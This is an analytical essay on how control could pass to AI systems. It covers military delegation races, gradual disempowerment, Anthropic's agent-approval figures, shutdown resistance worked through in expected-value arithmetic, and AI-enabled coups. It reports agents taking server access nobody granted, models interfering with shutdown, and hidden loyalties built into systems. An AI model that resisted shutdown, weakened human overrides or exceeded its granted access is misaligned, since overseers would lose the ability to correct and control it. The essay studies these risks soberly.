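But the Pentagon wanted to remove an existing limit, and its "any lawful use" wording left only the law in its place. The law is rather permissive here, since the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". The ruling also treats a model's refusal as a danger to the customer, although a refusal can equally be a safeguard. A developer that wants military contracts now has a reason to build models that refuse less.

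A former intelligence agency AI chief, writing in The Cipher Brief, wants the Pentagon to approve a model for one specific use at a time, after statistical tests of how well it does that job, instead of declaring it safe for government work in general. A public standard would then set the limits, rather than a supplier's contract, though the Pentagon would still be inspecting itself. He expects a "Super-Human" computer to arrive and thinks "we should never give it keys to the silos."

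Refusing was expensive for Anthropic, but the company could afford it. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business. It still raised $81.3 billion in its share offering on 19 November, the largest sum any company had raised that way. A smaller company that depended on military contracts could hardly have afforded to refuse.

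Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). A victory would protect Anthropic from the designation, but it wouldn't stop the Pentagon from buying another company's model without the same limits.

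## Could machines gain control without anyone deciding to hand it over?

Anthropic and the Pentagon argued publicly about what people should let a machine do, and judges ruled on part of the dispute. The fifth premise, that a machine has only the control people give it, is true only if control always passes this way, through a decision that others can contest. If control can pass in some other way, making such decisions carefully won't prevent it.

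### The brain in a vat

Pinker supports the premise in his 2019 essay by arguing that even a system with a will to power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation. To improve itself, it would need faster processors, the infrastructure that feeds them, and robots to act on the world. It could get these only if its victims worked to give it control of "vast portions of the engineered world".

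At present, machines largely depend on people to keep them running. Chip factories need thousands of suppliers, and people run the power stations and repair the cables. A machine that got rid of everybody tomorrow would probably stop working within weeks.

But people can cooperate without deciding to hand over control. Millions of people who would like to be rid of a dictator still collect his taxes and guard his borders, because he pays them and would punish anyone who refused alone. A machine with money could also hire strangers who didn't know whom they were working for. Companies are building much of what is on Pinker's list for commercial reasons, so a system that got into their data centres wouldn't need to build its own. OpenAI's agents did this on a small scale in July 2026, when they ran code on servers whose owners hadn't given them access. Even a machine that couldn't last a month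 without people could do them irreversible harm.

An AI's dependence on people also protects them only while it lasts. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents an economic model in which an AI that needs people gains from trading with them, but those gains fall to zero as its dependence ends. After that, any land, energy or material it leaves to people can reduce what it achieves. Contracts and property rights, which Hanson hopes will protect us, therefore last only as long as the AI gains more from trade than from breaking the rules.

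However, if the AI in the model can get what it wants without taking anything people have, they lose nothing when it stops trading with them. The bleak result therefore depends on the AI having insatiable goals, or at least wanting the same resources as we do. Nobody knows whether future systems will be like that.

Pinker's argument works well against a sudden takeover by an isolated machine, but it is much weaker if people have good reasons to keep connecting the machine to things.

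### A game of delegation

One such reason is competition. Imagine two rivals, A and B, that both use AI to defend their computer networks. Each can have a person approve the AI's actions, or let the AI decide on its own, which is faster. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B keeps human approval | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human approval** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
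| **A delegates** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B keeps human approval, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by keeping it too. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by keeping human approval. Whatever B does, A does better by delegating, and B can reason the same way. So both delegate and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by keeping human approval. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

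Each rival has decided to delegate, so the fifth premise is still literally true. But neither wanted both to delegate, and a rival that stopped on its own would reduce its payoff from 2 to 1.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thinks military competition carries another risk. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, he warns that the American security establishment will sometimes lose control of what it creates. Deterrence can discourage attacks, but it doesn't prevent accidents, and one country's accident with a computer virus or an AI system can harm its rivals too.

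Accidents that harm both sides can lower the payoffs without changing either side's choice. If each side's delegation causes accidents that reduce both sides' payoffs by 0.8 on average, a side that delegates alone still gets 3.2, more than the 3 it gets when neither delegates. If the other side has already delegated, delegating too gives 0.4 and holding back gives 0.2. Both therefore delegate and get 0.4 each, because neither bears all the damage its own machine does.

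A binding agreement changes the choice if it fines a side more than 1 for delegating. Between countries, no court can collect the fine, so each country has to detect the other's cheating and punish it by delegating too. If the payoffs are monthly and an agreement would otherwise hold for 24 months, a country that cheats gains 1 a month until the other notices and delegates, then loses 1 a month. If inspectors catch it after three months, it gains 3 and loses 21. If they take 13 months, it gains 13 and loses only 11.

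It is hard to check quickly whether an officer really approves each action, because that depends on software settings and office habits, which can change in an afternoon. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't detect these changes. Punishment also fails if a cheater can win outright before anyone notices, as it might with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

Danzig recommends agreements with rivals anyway, including shared controls and systems for reporting accidents. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), an interview with him, describes nuclear arms control as his model. Arms control took laborious negotiation and extensive verification, and the results were imperfect, but the world has nine nuclear powers instead of the dozens that many experts expected in the 1960s. He also wants engineers to build in safeguards from the start,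 because regaining control after people depend on a technology is "exceedingly costly, perhaps impossible".

AI companies already describe their position in much the same terms. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed a way to slow or pause advanced AI worldwide that everyone could verify. Such a pause would answer the company's objection to stopping while its rivals carry on. In cyber defence, The Cipher Brief's *The limits of human oversight at machine speed* warns that if an enemy's AI can exploit a weakness in minutes while the repair waits for a person's approval, "we are not in the same race." *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, adds that human oversight gets harder to restore as armed forces commit to buying autonomous weapons.

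The dilemma depends on delegation being worth the extra point. Paul Scharre, though worried about flash wars, told the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez that the United States and China are in an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race. He noted that AI takes up only about 1 per cent of the US defence budget. He thinks the winner will be whichever organisation learns to use the technology well, and hasty delegation could be a poor way to learn. If accidents from careless delegation lower a side's own payoff by more than one point, keeping human approval becomes the better choice and the dilemma disappears.

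Nuclear-armed rivals have kept people in their launch decisions through decades of hostility, helped by submarines that make an instant response less valuable. There is decent evidence that competition pushes people to delegate to machines where speed is an advantage, as in share trading and missile defence. It is still conjecture that competition would push them to delegate the most consequential decisions too.

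### Gradual dependence

People can keep the authority to decide and still lose any real choice. Breaking Defense retells Danzig's example from the eve of the First World War in 1914, when the German Kaiser asked whether he could fight Russia without involving France. His generals said no, because changing the mobilisation plan would throw the army into chaos. A general who had helped run the army's railways later argued that the plan could have been changed. The Kaiser had no way to check, so on that point he was bound by his experts and their timetable.

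Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend this worry to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could permanently lose control of their future without a sudden leap in AI's abilities, and without any machine plotting against them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers, and governments need taxes, soldiers and the consent of people who could otherwise strike or revolt.
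2. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at more and more of this work, including management and official decisions.
3. A firm or government that keeps people in those jobs falls behind those that don't, so it replaces them too.
4. Institutions then lose little by neglecting people, who have nothing left to withhold.
5. Changes in one part of society speed up changes in others. For example, firms that need no workers can lobby for laws that suit them, while news and entertainment made by AI help the new arrangements to seem normal.
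6. In the end people can't reverse the process, even if they notice it.

A fair amount of historical evidence supports the first step. In rich countries, about half of all tax revenue comes from personal income taxes and social security contributions, most of it from people's work. Many governments that rely on oil revenue instead give their citizens little say. But Norway was a firmly established democracy when it found oil, and remains one. That supports Pinker's view that laws and norms matter more than technology, at least where they were already in place before the money arrived.

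Like the pensioner with a large portfolio, people could lose influence in this way without becoming poor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people still hold formal authority but no longer meaningfully affect what happens. It counts the loss of influence as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain it. A parliament could keep passing laws that AI systems draft, explain and carry out, and its members might sincerely believe they were in charge.

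Critics have attacked the economic part of the argument most directly. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which its writer calls "very rough" notes, argues, much as Grace does, that people would lose their wages but the machines would enrich their human owners. It adds that governments could tax any AI wages at more than 50 per cent. The writer finds it hard to see how the leaders of a few powerful countries and companies, with truthful AI advisers, would let themselves lose control. The writer puts the chance of everyone losing power, if AI has been aligned with human goals, at about a tenth of the chance of a few people seizing it or of a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

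This is a good objection to the claim that *all* people would lose power, but it offers most people little comfort. The poorer half of American households own roughly 2.5 per cent of household wealth. If wages disappeared and all income went to owners in proportion to their wealth, that half would receive only the same small share of income unless the government redistributed some of the rest. The notes accept that the process could concentrate power severely.

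David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that competition can cause a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI is perfectly loyal. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a version of this that its writer found more convincing than expected, in which people choose assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers, and come to see anyone who warns them as a threat to their status. In that scenario, the sensible minority deploys less AI and owns a shrinking share of the economy.

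Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a different criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). Jedlička objects that society in these scenarios slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, and that every feedback loop makes matters worse. But people act on what they expect as well as on what has already happened. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Jedlička expects fear of advanced AI to cause major social conflict before the technology reaches any threshold, and thinks this conflict could slow or reverse AI's spread.

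People will probably resist losing control, but resistance works best while they still have something to withhold. A drivers' strike, for example, is powerful while lorries need drivers. *How to Count AIs* (2026) counters that people will still have the power to vote and to regulate AI. They will keep that power in law, but whether it restrains anyone will depend on who carries out the laws and whether voters can still find out what the machines are doing.

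The early steps of the argument are already visible in some kinds of office work. The later steps, in which institutions stop serving people and nobody can reverse the change, are conjecture. They are also the hardest to test, because a society that had recently begun to depend on AI would look much the same whether or not it could still end that dependence.

### How much people delegate today

The most detailed figures on delegation to AI agents come from Anthropic, which sells such agents. The figures are self-reported and mostly concern Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) covers how often users approve what the agent proposes, and its earlier study measured how long the agent works before stopping.

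| What Anthropic measured | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for permission to act that users approved | 97% | Mid-2026 |
| Proposed plans that users rejected | 39% | Mid-2026 |
| Interactive sessions that began with permission checks bypassed | 25% | Mid-2026 |
| Typical stretch of work without a pause | About 45 seconds | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Stretch that only one in a thousand exceeded | Rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 | October 2025 to January 2026 |

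Users approve 97 per cent of requests, but most of these are for harmless, routine commands, so the rate doesn't prove that users have stopped thinking. They look much harder at proposed plans and reject two in five. But many have plainly tired of approving each step, and in August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for its individual and team subscriptions. An automatic checker, rather than the user, now reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. In late October the company announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

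Anthropic says that in its tests the checker was at least as safe as the average user clicking through requests, so the change may well be an improvement. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But a user who ignores the notice and leaves the settings alone has given up approving the agent's actions without really deciding to. If control does pass to machines gradually, many of the steps will probably be sensible individually and easy to accept, like this one.

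Other figures suggest that people still direct the work. In about 400,000 sessions that Anthropic analysed, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Anthropic also found that people using its chat service had moved slightly back towards working with Claude instead of handing it whole tasks. In November 2025, 52 per cent of conversations were collaborative, up five percentage points, and 45 per cent were automated, down four.

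Delegation has grown fastest in AI research. Anthropic's index, published in September 2026, put the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads" at 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so the index is rough evidence at best. Surveying staff wouldn't necessarily be more reliable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an earlier Anthropic report, cites research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic's argument neglected the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it.

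As AI does work faster, human review takes up a larger share of the total time. The Next Web reports that checking code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic now that Claude writes so much of it. If a programmer takes ten hours to write a change and a colleague takes one hour to check it, the check is 9 per cent of the total time. If an AI writes the change in six minutes, the same check is 91 per cent, so a manager who wants to go faster has almost nothing to cut except the review.

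These figures show people delegating quickly in a field where they can usually undo a mistake. They are weak evidence of whether an army or a finance ministry would do the same.

### Resistance to being switched off

A system might also take control that nobody had given it, even by default. The usual argument is that being switched off would keep a system from achieving almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would all have a reason to avoid it. This is an example of instrumental convergence. Russell illustrates it with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

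The arithmetic is simple. Let the coffee be worth *V* to the robot, let *p* be the chance that somebody will switch the robot off before it gets there, and let *c* be the cost of preventing that. If nothing else counts in its objective, the robot does best to prevent the shutdown whenever

p × V > c

It needs no fear of death and no wish to dominate, so Pinker's distinction between intelligence and motivation doesn't dispose of the argument.

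In his 2019 Facebook exchange with Russell, LeCun answered that designers could add terms to the objective to prevent bad behaviour, and that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. He is right about a robot with one errand, but people want many AI systems to run networks or companies indefinitely. And a penalty for resisting shutdown works only if it covers every form of resistance, including persuading the owner to leave the machine on.

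Russell prefers to make machines unsure of what people want. He and three colleagues analysed this in a 2017 paper, *The Off-Switch Game*. Suppose a machine is considering an action worth +10 to its owner if she wants it and −20 if she doesn't, and it estimates a 90 per cent chance that she does. If it acts without asking her, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If it lets her decide and she always chooses correctly, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9, because she will stop the action when it's bad. The machine therefore has a reason to let her keep the ability to switch it off.

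The machine's reason to defer to its owner weakens as it becomes more confident. If she wrongly blocks a share *w* of good actions, letting her decide is worth 9 × (1 − w), so the machine does better to ignore her once *w* exceeds about 22 per cent. If it is 99 per cent sure that she wants the action, that threshold falls to 2 per cent. A superhuman machine would often be very sure of what its supervisor wants, and the supervisor would often be wrong.

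*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers two objections to the idea that a system with the wrong goals would try to take over: a system may need only moderate power to achieve its goals, and specialised systems may have no use for general power. The paper accepts that both have some merit but argues that extreme resources would still serve many open-ended goals better than moderate ones. It concludes that settling the question would take extensive empirical evidence.

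A system might weaken people's control even if it cared about their welfare. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a human override can obstruct almost any plan, whatever its goal, while an objective that measures only people's welfare gives very little weight to losing the override. It could then be rational for a single system to weaken the override, even with no competitor forcing it to. The paper compares the result to Alexis de Tocqueville's description of a government that is "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". The argument is purely theoretical, but it shows that making a system kind would not be enough to make it obedient.

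Experiments so far are hard to interpret. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that some language models had interfered with a shutdown to finish a set of maths problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the interference stopped when the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority, which suggests that it came from unclear instructions rather than a drive to stay on. The agents that escaped in July 2026 are stronger evidence that systems will take access nobody gave them to finish a task. But no system is known to have kept control for long while people were trying to stop it, and whether a superhuman one could is still unknown.

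### People who use AI to escape the checks on themselves

Some people might want to help a machine out of Pinker's vat, because the machine would free them from depending on everyone else. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that seizing a country has always required many people's cooperation, and that AI could replace those people with systems that don't refuse.

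AI could help one person or a small group seize power in several ways. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI that obeys him personally. A system's developers could build in a loyalty that they hide from its buyers. Or a few people at a company or in a government could keep the most capable systems for themselves.

Refusals have mattered in the past. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempt collapsed within three days. If a plot needs 100 people to obey, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is only 0.6 per cent (0.95¹⁰⁰). If it needs ten people, the chance is 60 per cent. Real refusals aren't independent, and a plot can survive some of them, but needing fewer people still helps the plotters.

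AI companies also promise their customers that fewer people will be able to do the same work. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Most businesses would benefit greatly from this, and so would a secret police force. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 full-time staff to watch 16 million people, and much of their work was reading and listening, which AI can now do.

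Pinker wrote in 2019 that democratic governments lack "the will and the means" to impose total surveillance on "an obstreperous people". AI may supply the means by doing work that once required tens of thousands of willing employees. His main point survives because the will still depends on laws and norms, but preventing such surveillance would then depend more heavily on them.

Davidson and his co-authors propose that developers train AI to refuse to help with a coup, that independent auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have exclusive access to the strongest systems. But a system that can refuse its user is slightly less under human control, which is a drawback for anyone who also worries about machines taking control. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that preventing machine takeover is in tension with preventing misuse, since an AI that faithfully pursues its user's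 goals is also more useful to a user with terrible ones. It holds that people could still avoid both dangers with some luck.

Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, and we don't know how well AI could replace soldiers, whose work includes physical tasks such as holding buildings. The motive is clear, though, because people have seized power throughout history. A ruler who succeeded this way wouldn't mean to give a machine sole control. But he would rely on machines for his police, army and advice, and he would have removed the people who could have helped him if the machines stopped obeying.
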